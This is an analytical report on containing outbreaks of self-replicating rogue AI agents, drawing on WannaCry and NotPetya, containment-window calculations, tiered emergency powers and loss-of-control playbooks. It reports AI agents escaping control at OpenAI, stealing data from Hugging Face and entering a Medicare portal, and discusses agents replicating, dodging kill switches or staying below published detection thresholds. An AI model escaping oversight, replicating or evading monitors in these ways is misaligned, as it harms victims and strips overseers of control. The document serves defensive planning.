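NotPetya still did more damage than WannaCry. The White House put NotPetya's total at about $10 billion, while estimates for WannaCry go up to about $4 billion. Kryptos Logic's December report lists at least $300 million at the delivery company FedEx, $200 million to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, and $135 million in lost revenue at the drug maker Merck. Merck's total losses later turned out to be several times higher.

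### One surviving server

NotPetya entered Maersk through a single computer in its Odessa office that had M.E.Doc installed. It spread through the company's worldwide network, and staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the whole network. By then Maersk had lost most of its servers and tens of thousands of computers. Trucks queued outside its port terminals because nobody could look up which containers they had come for.

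Maersk had backups of many servers but not of its domain controllers, the servers that store a company's user accounts and control who can log in to what. It had about 150 domain controllers around the world, and they constantly copied their data to one another. If one failed, the others could replace it, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once.

A power cut in Ghana had taken one of Maersk's domain controllers offline before the attack, so the worm never reached it. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the controller's data to the recovery team in Britain, and nobody at the Ghanaian office had a British visa. An employee therefore flew to Nigeria with the disk and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London. Maersk used the data to rebuild its network, and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

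Maersk was lucky that the server survived, but perhaps not extraordinarily lucky. If each of 150 servers has a 0.5 percent chance of being offline on a given day, there is about an even chance that at least one of them is. A company can avoid relying on those odds by keeping a backup on a disconnected disk. Maersk had approved and budgeted for better security, including a more divided network, but hadn't carried out the plan.

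### Chance and preparation

In both outbreaks, chance and preparation usually worked together.

| What limited the damage | Chance | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's patch | The worms came after the patch instead of before it | Microsoft wrote the patch, and many owners installed it |
| WannaCry's address | The authors included a check that an outsider could trigger | Hutchins routinely registered such addresses and had servers ready |
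| Failure of WannaCry's later versions | The versions that ignored the address couldn't encrypt files | Researchers quickly registered the new addresses |
| NHS emergency care | The attack came on a Friday | Staff had procedures for major incidents |
| NotPetya's limited reach | The worm didn't search the Internet and destroyed its own hosts | Some companies had divided their networks |
| Maersk's recovery | A power cut saved one domain controller | Maersk had backups of other servers |

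The patch was the most valuable preparation against WannaCry and would have prevented the outbreak if everyone had installed it. It was much less effective against NotPetya, which could spread from one unpatched machine to patched ones. Dividing networks into separate segments would have helped against both.

### Did luck stop WannaCry?

Mackenzie attributes the end of the outbreak to a researcher "getting a lucky break," and the title of Hutchins's own account calls it an accident. Kryptos Logic, Hutchins's employer, objected in its May report that "this was no accident," because he had been doing his normal job. The company was praising its own employee, but its objection is reasonable.

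The registration worked because the worm contained a check that somebody could trigger from outside, and somebody triggered it quickly. The check was such good luck for defenders that, after the FBI arrested Hutchins in August 2017 over unrelated malware, some people suggested he had planted it himself to become a hero. Grooten (2017) responded to the rumor in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* by explaining how the check worked.

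Habit played a much larger part in triggering the check, because Hutchins routinely registered the unowned addresses he found in malware. Registering an address costs about $10, so several thousand a year cost tens of thousands of dollars, far less than one more hour of WannaCry would have cost. Nearly all of these registrations yield only a list of victims. But if one worm in 100 contains a flaw like WannaCry's, researchers who register every unowned address they find will stop most of those flawed worms without knowing in advance which ones they are. In that sense the habit is an institution, and other people were part of it. Hutchins learned of the outbreak from the National Cyber Security Centre's sharing platform and got his sample through a fellow researcher. His company already had contacts at the FBI, which helped to notify victims abroad.

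Somebody else would probably have registered the address eventually, since other researchers were studying the worm the same day. But a short delay could have done a lot of damage. At its average speed, WannaCry would have needed only about another hour and a half to encrypt the two to three million machines that it later entered harmlessly.

This arrangement was also fragile. Nobody was scheduled to be on duty, and on the day it depended on Hutchins, who was on holiday and had gone out to lunch. He also didn't know what registering the address would do. Another worm could be designed to start destroying files as soon as an address answers, and a researcher with the same habit would then set it off. For a few minutes that evening, his team thought he had done this. His experience with thousands of earlier addresses gave him good reason to think the risk was small, but he took it on everyone's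 behalf without asking anyone.

Defenders had a way to stop WannaCry by luck, and they used it within hours because of the researchers' habits. People planning for the next outbreak can't control luck, but they can pay for more researchers with those habits and make sure one is always on duty.

### What would carry over to an adaptive agent

A kill switch like WannaCry's is the least likely of these defenses to work against an agent that can change its own behavior. Somebody produced a version of WannaCry without the kill switch in only two days, and the Toronto agents sometimes rewrote their own code. A copy that quits as soon as it starts can't learn from the failure, but the copy that made it might notice that its copies never respond and look for the reason. The switch might then work only until one copy found the cause and passed on a corrected version.

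An agent would also lack the features that limited NotPetya. It would have no obvious reason to destroy the machines it runs on, and if it ran out of machines in one company, it could look for a connection to another. Defenders shouldn't expect a population of agents to die out on its own within hours.

On the other hand, defenders should have more time. Hutchins argues in his 2026 article that generative AI is one of the slowest forms of automation, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello." He also points to a test by the AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over the whole of a deliberately vulnerable, undefended simulated company network in only three of ten attempts. The speed comparison is convincing, but the failure rate may fall, given how quickly Anthropic's models improved in Palisade's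 tests.

Hutchins's main advice is to rely less on people reacting to alerts. He recommends dividing networks so that most machines can't contact one another, and automatically isolating a machine when it triggers a type of alert that is rarely false. An isolated machine can be back online in minutes, while a company that has lost its whole network may need weeks. Expel's *AI malware* quotes Hutchins as saying that criminals had programs that rewrite their own code long before AI, and recommends detecting malware by what it does rather than how it looks. An agent that changes its tactics as well as its code would be harder to catch that way, but dividing networks should still work against it, because it would still have to move from one machine to the next.

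Offline backups would also still work, since no agent can alter a disconnected disk. NotPetya struck within minutes, so any backup from the day before was clean. But an agent that had been present undetected for a month could be in every backup from that month, and defenders would need older ones.

Defenders might also have to manage without anything like the ransom notes that alerted victims of both worms. The damaged versions of WannaCry display nothing. In August 2019, more than two years after the outbreak, Sophos blocked 4.3 million WannaCry attacks on its customers. Most owners of the machines that sent them probably didn't know their machines were infected.

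## Playbooks, standing authority and exercises

Defenders can make many of their decisions before an outbreak begins. A playbook lists in writing the steps to take in a given kind of emergency, so people don't have to spend time working them out. Standing authority lets defenders act without waiting for permission. In an exercise, people act out an invented emergency and find out which of their contacts and assumptions are wrong.

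These tools depend on one another. Suppose copies of a rogue agent are running on accounts at two hosting companies, and an engineer at one of them gets a convincing alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday. She needs five hours to work out what to do, and nobody who can approve her plan is available until 9 a.m. on Monday. She then needs six hours to reach the other company, because the person on her contact list has left. The companies close the accounts at 3 p.m. on Monday, 69 hours after the alert.

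| What the company had prepared | Time from alert to action | 100 copies become, if they double daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 hours | 734 |
| A playbook | 69 hours | 734 |
| Standing authority | 11 hours | 137 |
| A playbook and standing authority | 6 hours | 119 |
| Both, and an exercise that corrected the contact list | 1 hour | 103 |

A playbook alone saves no time here, because the engineer would know by 6 p.m. what to do but still have to wait until Monday for permission. If she can act without asking, the playbook nearly halves the remaining delay.

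The window formula gives a way to compare this kind of preparation with hiring more people. If the population doubles every T days, acting S days sooner has the same effect on containment as multiplying removal capacity by

2^(S/T)

Saving four days is worth as much as quadrupling the clean-up team if the population doubles every two days, and as much as making the team 16 times as large if it doubles daily. Written permission costs far less than expanding the team by either amount.

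### Plans that already exist

The US government has had standard procedures for ordinary cyberattacks since November 2021. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) give federal civilian agencies one procedure for break-ins and another for weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. The break-in procedure runs from preparation through detection, containment and removal to a review afterwards. Industrial Cyber's *CISA reveals federal government cybersecurity incident and vulnerability response playbooks* adds that the playbooks define key terms and set thresholds for reporting and coordination. Shared definitions save time during an attack because agencies don't have to argue about what counts as an incident.

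These playbooks would help an agency clear rogue agents from its own machines. They are less useful for an outbreak on machines belonging to thousands of private owners, because CISA wrote them for federal agencies. The procedure for break-ins applies to confirmed malicious activity, so staff could lose time debating whether a program with no known attacker behind it is malicious.

CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented incident. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises were meant to go beyond conventional cyber incidents and find out what companies and governments should tell one another. About 150 experts contributed, and CISA published the resulting playbook in January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025)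 describes it as guidance for AI developers, providers and users on sharing information voluntarily. The playbook could spare a company hours of working out whom to call and what to include, but it doesn't give anyone permission to switch off a machine.

Britain has recognised loss of control of AI as a risk but has done less to give the government powers to respond. In February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister told Parliament that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another minister, asked how departments coordinate their preparations for such a scenario, pointed to research at the AI Security Institute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, as Whittaker reports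 in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general law for emergencies, would be an obvious place to add such powers, and the government is now preparing a review of it.

European Union member states adopted a revised blueprint for cyber crises in June 2025. It sets out how national and European bodies work together when an incident is too large for one country. The blueprint covers cyber crises in general, but these bodies could use it for rogue agents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. This at least settles in advance that an AI incident can be a national emergency.

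### Washington after the summer of 2026

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report should appear in early 2027. Its charter also requires it to review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. By 16 October, the Force had begun work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

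The phrase "existing authorities" limits what the review can achieve. The review could lead to faster orders to federal agencies, or settle who is in charge when an AI agent has no known operator. But CISA, the agency that would probably lead the removal of copies, can't order private companies to disconnect machines, and only new law would change that. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of them runs CISA. The Force also has the job of keeping America ahead in AI, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." Its officials may therefore hesitate to shut down an American company's systems.

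In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. Prosecutors have to notify the task force at certain stages of a case if it asks them to, but ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that they can skip the notice if public safety is in imminent danger or evidence could disappear. This exception is a small example of standing authority because nobody has to approve it at the time, but it speeds up prosecution rather than the removal of copies.

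### Proposals for loss-of-control emergencies

Researchers have tried to write plans specifically for AI systems that escape human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on the warning signs, and that developers write rules for escalating an alarm, rehearse them regularly, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures.

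*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts incidents by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to stop. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. A deviation becomes bounded loss of control roughly when the economic damage is large enough for US agencies to treat it as a national event.

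A young population of rogue agents would count as a deviation, the lowest category on this scale, because a few hundred copies do little damage and a small team can remove them. If officials took that rating as a reason to wait, they would miss the containment window. Stix and colleagues don't recommend waiting, and they list as open questions which deviations are warnings of something worse and how people should respond to them.

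Despite its title, Apollo's playbook is mostly about prevention. It recommends considering, before an AI system is put to work, how dangerous a malfunction would be in that setting. It also recommends limiting what the system can reach and giving it only the permissions its task requires. These measures make an outbreak less likely but don't speed up the response to one. The playbook also calls for wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, but it leaves a full treatment of such safeguards to others.

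In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, for example when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately works against its overseers. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures prepared in advance and easy to reset. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorize each step and maintain it until they have verified that the threat is gone. These steps range from closer monitoring and isolating particular machines to cutting off electricity, which would catastrophically harm bystanders but is meant to prevent something worse.

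The division is sensible for large measures, since nobody should cut off a country's electricity automatically. For small measures, it could delay the response too long. Defenders who find the first copies usually can't tell whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary, and the response to a rogue agent that resists removal would require deliberate authorization. Automatically isolating a single machine makes sense whether the cause is an accident or an adversary.

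*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes graded warning levels rather than response measures. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 a consistent pattern across several uses, and level 4 widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the report, explained in the institute's *Q&A* that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse the situation.

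| Proposal | What sets off a response | What people would do | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Signs and thresholds that still have to be agreed | Rapid, flexible containment | Developers, under escalation rules they write, in coordination with governments |
| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence, with the response to early warnings left open | Limit what AI systems can do, and prepare emergency plans | The organizations using AI, and policymakers |
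| Gruetzemacher | Type of incident and three classes of severity | From isolating a machine to cutting off electricity | Automatic systems for accidents, national security officials for adversaries |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Five warning levels | The levels guide the timing of a response | Policymakers |

All of these scales rise with harm or spread, so their usefulness against a growing population depends largely on the threshold chosen. With 1,000 removals a day and a two-day doubling time, waiting for 1,000 copies instead of 100 cuts the time left before growth outpaces removals from 9.7 days to about three. Verma's question about reversibility is a better guide than damage so far, but officials have to ask it about the near future, because an outbreak that people can reverse now may be beyond their control within days.

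### Stock-market circuit breakers

Gruetzemacher compares his automatic measures to trading halts on stock markets, a good example of action authorized in advance. Everyone knows the rules beforehand, and nobody has to judge whether a panic is justified. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the day. The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m.

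In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7 percent rule halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th, the index fell past the limit almost as soon as the market opened. Trading resumed after each halt, and the index never reached the 13 percent limit. On three of the four days it closed lower than it had been at the halt, so the halts didn't end the panic. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. But all four times, the rule stopped trading without waiting for anyone to decide.

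Regulators needed several attempts to set the right thresholds for halting trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The main indexes fell roughly 9 percent at their lowest point, too little to trigger the rules then in force. The present thresholds, which regulators approved in 2012, would have caught a fall of that size earlier in the day. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with limits of 5 and 7 percent. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many observers blamed the narrow gap between the limits, because investors who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second.

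A halt for rogue agents would be harder to design than a stock-market halt. Nobody has a running count of copies, whereas the stock market has one public number to watch. Freezing some machines would also leave copies on the others free to multiply, while a trading halt stops the whole market. And traders can only guess how others will behave near a limit, but an agent that had read the rules could deliberately stay below it. Defenders can reduce that problem by publishing who may act and for how long while keeping the exact detection thresholds secret.

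### A tiered scheme

A workable scheme would allow small steps on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for larger ones. The following version is an illustration with rough time limits.

| Tier | Trigger | Permitted action | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One alert from an agreed list | The engineer on duty freezes an account or blocks a machine's new outgoing connections | 4 hours | A supervisor calls the customer and checks the evidence |
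| 2 | A second, independent sign, or proof that a compromised machine is attacking others | The duty manager isolates all matching machines and warns other companies and the government | 24 hours | A senior manager who didn't give the order |
| 3 | Two organizations confirm related copies, and their number is rising | A named official orders hosting companies and Internet providers to close accounts and filter matching traffic | 72 hours | A judge, who can also award compensation |
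| 4 | The number is still rising after a day of tier 3 | The head of government disconnects affected parts of the network, except hospitals and emergency services | 24 hours | The legislature or a court approves any renewal |

Tier 1 follows from the rule for acting on doubtful alarms, under which even a 1 percent chance of an outbreak can justify a minor, reversible step. In tier 2, the manager may already be fairly sure that an outbreak is under way, provided the second sign is independent of the first.

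Suppose the population doubles every two days and defenders first notice it at 100 copies. If tier 3 begins two days later and tier 4 a day after that, there will be 200 copies at tier 3 and 283 at tier 4. A team removing 1,000 copies a day can shrink a population of up to 2,885, so both numbers are far below its limit. If the population instead doubles every two hours and ten minutes, the same team's limit is 130 copies, which the population reaches about 50 minutes after the first alert. Tiers 3 and 4 would come much too late, and only measures that a machine or a single person on duty can start would make a difference.

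Companies could adopt the first two tiers without a new law. A hosting company can state in its contracts that it may freeze an account for up to four hours after certain alerts. Its engineer then has standing authority, and its customers know what they have agreed to. In the United States, the third tier would need legislation.

The time limits could end containment too early. Gruetzemacher warns that if defenders lift containment before they have eliminated the threat, they are back where they started. A rogue agent might have left dormant copies that restart as soon as the connection returns. The limits should therefore apply to the order as a whole, but a machine where someone has found a copy should stay isolated until it is clean. A frozen account can reopen after four hours if nobody has found anything suspicious about it.

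Checks between governments take time too. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a test with eight criteria that officials would apply one after another. Each extra criterion reduces the risk of a needless diplomatic alarm, but if each takes three hours to settle, the test takes a full day. Officials could avoid most of that delay by sending an informal warning at tier 2 and using the full test only to decide whether to make a formal request.

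### False triggers, misuse and the wrong plan

The most common mistake under this scheme would be freezing an innocent customer's account. In the earlier example of ten million unusual events, a good detector raised about 10,000 false alarms and 99 real ones. If each mistaken freeze costs $10,000 and each justified freeze avoids a loss of $1.5 million, the false alarms cost $100 million and the real ones save about $149 million. The net benefit of about $49 million disappears if real outbreaks are half as common. If a phone call reopened most accounts within minutes and cut the cost of a mistaken freeze to $2,000, the false alarms would cost only $20 million.

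Attackers could also cause false alarms on purpose, for instance by planting suspicious files on a competitor's rented servers. A cap on how many accounts one person can freeze limits the damage. An engineer might be allowed to freeze 50 accounts in an hour by herself, but need a second person's approval to freeze more. The cap would also slow her down in a real outbreak, but a colleague on the same shift can answer within minutes.

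A more serious objection is that governments could use a power to disconnect networks to silence people. A government facing protests, for example, could cite signs of a rogue agent as a pretext. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act shows one way to limit emergency powers. Ministers can make emergency regulations quickly, but these lapse after 30 days at the latest, or within seven days of reaching Parliament if it doesn't approve them. Thirty days is far longer than tier 4 should need. Even a short limit won't restrain a government that controls its courts and legislature, but such a government could cut off the Internet without this scheme.

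The last objection is that real events rarely match the plan. A half-hour crash in 2010 didn't trigger the American trading halts then in force, and a plan for rogue agents could be just as wrong about their speed or methods. This is a good argument against detailed scenarios, but a weaker one against settling who may do what. Whatever the agent turns out to be, somebody will have to freeze accounts, isolate machines and warn other companies. A playbook organized around those actions should be useful in more situations than one organized around a particular kind of attack. It also needs a rule for situations it doesn't fit, such as allowing one named person to depart from it if she records why.

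### Do exercises shorten the response?

The evidence is thin, because the most relevant exercises have produced advice without showing that anyone later responded faster. CISA used its two AI exercises to write a playbook. RAND held an exercise on a "Robot Insurgency," in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. Their wish for a plan is believable, but after hours of improvising they would probably have wanted one whether or not it would have helped.

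Comparing organizations that rehearse with those that don't also wouldn't settle whether rehearsal speeds up response. An organization that has time for exercises probably also has more security staff and better equipment, and would respond faster anyway. During WannaCry, the British health service's familiar emergency procedures worked better than a cyber plan it had never tested locally, which fits the idea that rehearsal matters. But that is one case, and the familiar procedures had also been used in many real emergencies.

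Experience doesn't automatically make people respond faster. The second escape at OpenAI went on for more than 11 days even though staff had just dealt with the first, because their leaders hadn't understood the first one. An exercise that involves only technicians could fail to speed up the response for the same reason.

A regulator could test whether exercises speed up the response at fairly low cost. It could rent accounts at 40 hosting companies and run a harmless program that imitates the early signs of a rogue agent. The regulator would then randomly choose 20 of the companies for an exercise, repeat the test some months later without warning, and compare how long each group took to freeze the account. The test should include weekends, when Hugging Face missed its alert. Tabletop exercises tend to hide this kind of delay because everyone is already in the room.

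The case for exercises is stronger where they look for specific faults, such as wrong phone numbers, because the benefit of fixing these is clear without a controlled trial. If a response depends on ten contacts and each has a 5 percent chance of being out of date, the chance that all ten work is about 60 percent. If regular test calls cut the risk to 1 percent per contact, the chance that all ten work rises to about 90 percent.

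## How wide the containment window would be

Saving a few hours through better preparation could determine whether defenders contain a population that doubles every hour, but would hardly matter against one that doubles every two weeks. The table shows how many copies a single rogue agent would become before defenders start removing them.

A well-prepared hosting company could respond in about an hour at best. In 2020, CISA gave federal agencies about a day to disconnect SolarWinds' program. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the theft of data at Hugging Face nine days after the theft began, and the Australian government took 84 days to learn that agents had entered its Medicare portal.

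The number of copies is

2^(delay / doubling time)

With a doubling time of two days, a delay of nine days allows 4.5 doublings, which turns one copy into about 23 (2^4.5). "Saturated" means the copies would need more than two million machines, about the peak size of the Kimwolf botnet. The last column gives the longest delay after which 1,000 removals a day could still shrink the population.

| Doubling time | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 9 days | After 84 days | Containment window |
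|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | saturated | saturated | saturated | saturated | none |
| 1 hour (Palisade's chain, if every attempt worked) | 2 | saturated | saturated | saturated | 5.9 hours |
| 1.6 days (average for the Toronto worm) | 1 | 1.5 | 49 | saturated | 18 days |
| 2 days | 1 | 1.4 | 23 | saturated | 23 days |
| 1 week | 1 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4,096 | 93 days |
| 2 weeks (renting at a 5 percent profit) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 64 | 200 days |

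If agents doubled roughly every 1.2 to 4 days, as results from the Toronto worm and the smaller model in Anthropic's tests suggest, the containment window would be 13 to 50 days. If nobody noticed the population until it reached 100 copies, defenders would have 5 to 23 days left to choose and begin a response. These are probably the best estimates for agents like those of 2026, though they come from experiments in which nobody was defending the machines.

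The formula also gives the fastest growth that defenders could contain at each response time. If they respond within an hour, they can contain a population that doubles every 15 minutes or more slowly. The minimum doubling time rises to about three hours if they take a day, 21 hours if they take nine days, and about 6.4 days if they take 84 days.

Nobody has measured how many copies defenders could remove in a day, so the figure of 1,000 a day is a guess. Maersk reinstalled about 4,900 machines a day after NotPetya, but it owned all of them. The guess can be rough, because even a tenfold drop to 100 removals a day only shortens the window for a two-day doubling time from 23 days to 16.

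The starting number of copies can matter more. If somebody released 1,000 copies at once, for instance through a tampered software update, the window would shrink from 23 days to three. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who argues that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. NotPetya's attackers reached companies all over Ukraine through a single accounting program.

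### What would widen the window

Four changes could help defenders: noticing sooner, deciding sooner, removing more copies a day, and slowing the copies down. The next table compares them for three outbreaks, each starting from one copy, with defenders removing 1,000 copies a day. The delays are assumptions, except for two: 14 days is the median time intruders went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and 84 days comes from the Medicare case.

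| | Doubles every hour | Doubles every 2 days | Doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 2 hours | 14 days | 84 days |
| Decision delay | 6 hours | 4 days | 4 days |
| Time to put removal into effect | 1 hour | 2 days | 2 days |
| Result without changes | 3.1 hours too late | 3 days to spare | 3 days to spare |
| Gain from halving the detection delay | 1 hour | 7 days | 42 days |
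| Gain from halving the decision delay | 3 hours | 2 days | 2 days |
| Gain from ten times the removal capacity | 3.3 hours | 6.6 days | 23 days |
| Gain from doubling the doubling time | 7.9 hours | 27 days | 107 days |

Slowing the copies' growth gains the most time in all three outbreaks. If W is the window and T is the original doubling time, doubling T lengthens the window by W + 2T. The table slightly overstates this gain because it assumes that detection takes the same time however fast the copies multiply. If defenders notice a population only when it reaches 100 copies, slower growth also delays detection. The gain in the two-day case then falls from 27 days to about 14, which is still twice what defenders would gain from ten times the capacity.

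The ranking of the other three methods depends on the outbreak. Halving a delay gains more time than a tenfold increase in capacity if the delay is longer than 6.6 doubling times. For a population that doubles every two days, that threshold is about 13 days, so halving a 14-day detection delay is only slightly better than hiring ten times as many people. For a population that doubles every hour, the threshold is 6.6 hours, so halving a six-hour delay in deciding who may act gains almost as much time as a tenfold increase in staff. In the two-day case, halving the decision delay would gain more time than halving the detection delay if the decision delay were longer, for example because lawyers spent a month arguing over who could order a shutdown.

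When detection takes very long, halving the delay can help more than halving the growth rate, although neither may be enough alone. Suppose a population doubles every two days and nobody notices it for 84 days. With the same six days for the decision and the start of removal, the response begins on day 90, outside the 23-day window. Halving the detection delay brings the response forward by 42 days, to day 48. Doubling the doubling time instead extends the window by 27 days, to 50 days. Defenders would fail with either change alone, but with both they would have two days to spare.

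Cost also changes the ranking. Standing authority costs a company very little, so it is worth having first, even though it gains little time in two of the three outbreaks. By contrast, doubling the doubling time might require automatic isolation on half of all the machines the agent could attack.

### How wrong the laboratory speeds could be

The experiments could easily overstate growth because the researchers chose vulnerable targets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the Toronto experiment as stronger evidence of an AI worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to stay hidden, because the researchers made the network vulnerable on purpose and didn't try to hide the worm.

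Suppose only one in ten machines outside the laboratory is as easy to break into as those in Toronto, and the agent spends most of its time looking for such machines. The doubling time would rise from 1.6 days to 16, and the window would grow from 18 days to nearly eight months.

The experiments could also understate growth. A better model would fail less often, and faster chips would shorten the time it spends planning. If the Toronto worm spread ten times as fast, it would double every 3.8 hours, and the window would be 30 hours. Both of these tenfold errors seem possible, so the 18-day figure is a rough guide at most.

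Access to data centers would probably speed up growth the most. Setting up a copy takes days on TV boxes but might take only about an hour on a machine with a fast GPU. Zhou and Freeman call data-center GPUs a clear, high-value target for this kind of malware. The Korea Times notes that their experiments didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centers. However, Palisade's agents had already spread across rented GPU servers.

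Fast growth on such machines might not last long, because an agent could enter few of them. If it could reach 500 GPU servers and doubled every hour, it would fill them in about nine hours and then have to spread more slowly through cheaper devices. But the early burst would still shorten the containment window. If the 500 copies then doubled every two days, defenders would have about five days from that point, instead of the 23 days they would have against a single copy.

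An agent might also write an ordinary worm that doesn't carry a model. Sabin, citing the *New York Times*, reports that researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the owners' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. A worm like that could spread at the speed of conventional malware, even if the AI took weeks to write it, so the measured doubling times of AI agents don't limit how fast an attack started by an agent could spread. If the worm had only one way in, though, a single patch could stop it.

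### Scenarios and forecasts

The "Rogue Replication Timeline" (Ånestrand, 2025), a variation on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, estimates how large a rogue population could become. In this scenario, somebody releases a capable open-weight model in mid-2026. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately send out agents with instructions to replicate and some cryptocurrency to get started. About 100,000 rogue agents are running by November 2026, a million in early 2027, and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Of those running in November, 70 percent are earning money, 20 percent are engaged in cyberwarfare, and 3 percent have destructive goals.

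The copies in the scenario don't need to multiply very fast, and the outcome depends more on the slow response. Growth from one copy at the start of July to 100,000 at the start of November implies a doubling time of about a week, or about 18 days if people released 1,000 copies at the start. In both cases, defenders who could remove 1,000 copies a day would have about three months to begin. In the scenario, governments put together their teams too late, and there are soon so many copies that eliminating them would mean shutting down most data centers.

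By mid-November 2026, nobody had publicly reported even a small self-sustaining population. A few hundred copies could be running unnoticed, but 100,000 agents committing fraud and attacking infrastructure would be very hard to miss. Ånestrand's predictions about what AI would be able to do were closer. An open-weight model replicated in simplified tests in 2026, and Sabin reports that by September criminals and government hackers were using groups of agents to automate attacks.

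Ånestrand's scenario is probably wrong to have most agents pay for their computing power out of their earnings, since the available evidence suggests that real agents seldom earn as much as they cost. Ånestrand may also have overestimated how many people would want to release a rogue agent once they could. An agent that succeeds only in a simplified test isn't yet much use to a criminal, so the same timeline could still begin later.

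Dario Amodei's warning can't be checked yet. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, dates it to 12 September 2026, so his six to 12 months run from March to September 2027. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei imagined a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worried that it could take over the Internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was describing what such a swarm could do, not predicting that one will appear, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if none appeared in 2027.

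The warning is weaker on the supply of machines than on speed. At a doubling time of two days, one copy would become a billion in 60 days, or 30 doublings, but the agent would have to find a billion machines that it could enter and use. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole Internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. An agent that controlled 1 percent of those billion machines would not control the Internet, but defenders would still have ten million machines to clean.

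Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, similarly argued that an AI swarm's need for a model and computing power gives defenders a "leash" they never had on earlier botnets. Ordinary botnets cost little to run once they have taken over their devices. A commercial provider can cut off a swarm that uses its model, and an attacker using an open-weight model has to pay for computing power.

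His argument is strong for agents that rent servers but weaker for those that steal them, because the victim then pays the bill. Attackers can also easily escape a model provider's control by switching to open-weight models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, reported several cases in which attackers did this after running into Claude's safeguards. But attackers who steal computing power still need to find machines with enough of it, which may limit them.

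John Thickstun also thinks hardware makes a takeover unlikely soon. He told Gulf News that the danger would feel more realistic if there were evidence that these models could replicate on other systems. Palisade and the Toronto researchers had already published such evidence for smaller models, so his objection now depends mainly on how much those models can do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who advises OpenAI on risk, attributed the Hugging Face attack to negligence rather than a super-capable AI. If he is right, securing tests better would make an accidental escape less likely but wouldn't affect how fast a deliberately released agent could spread.

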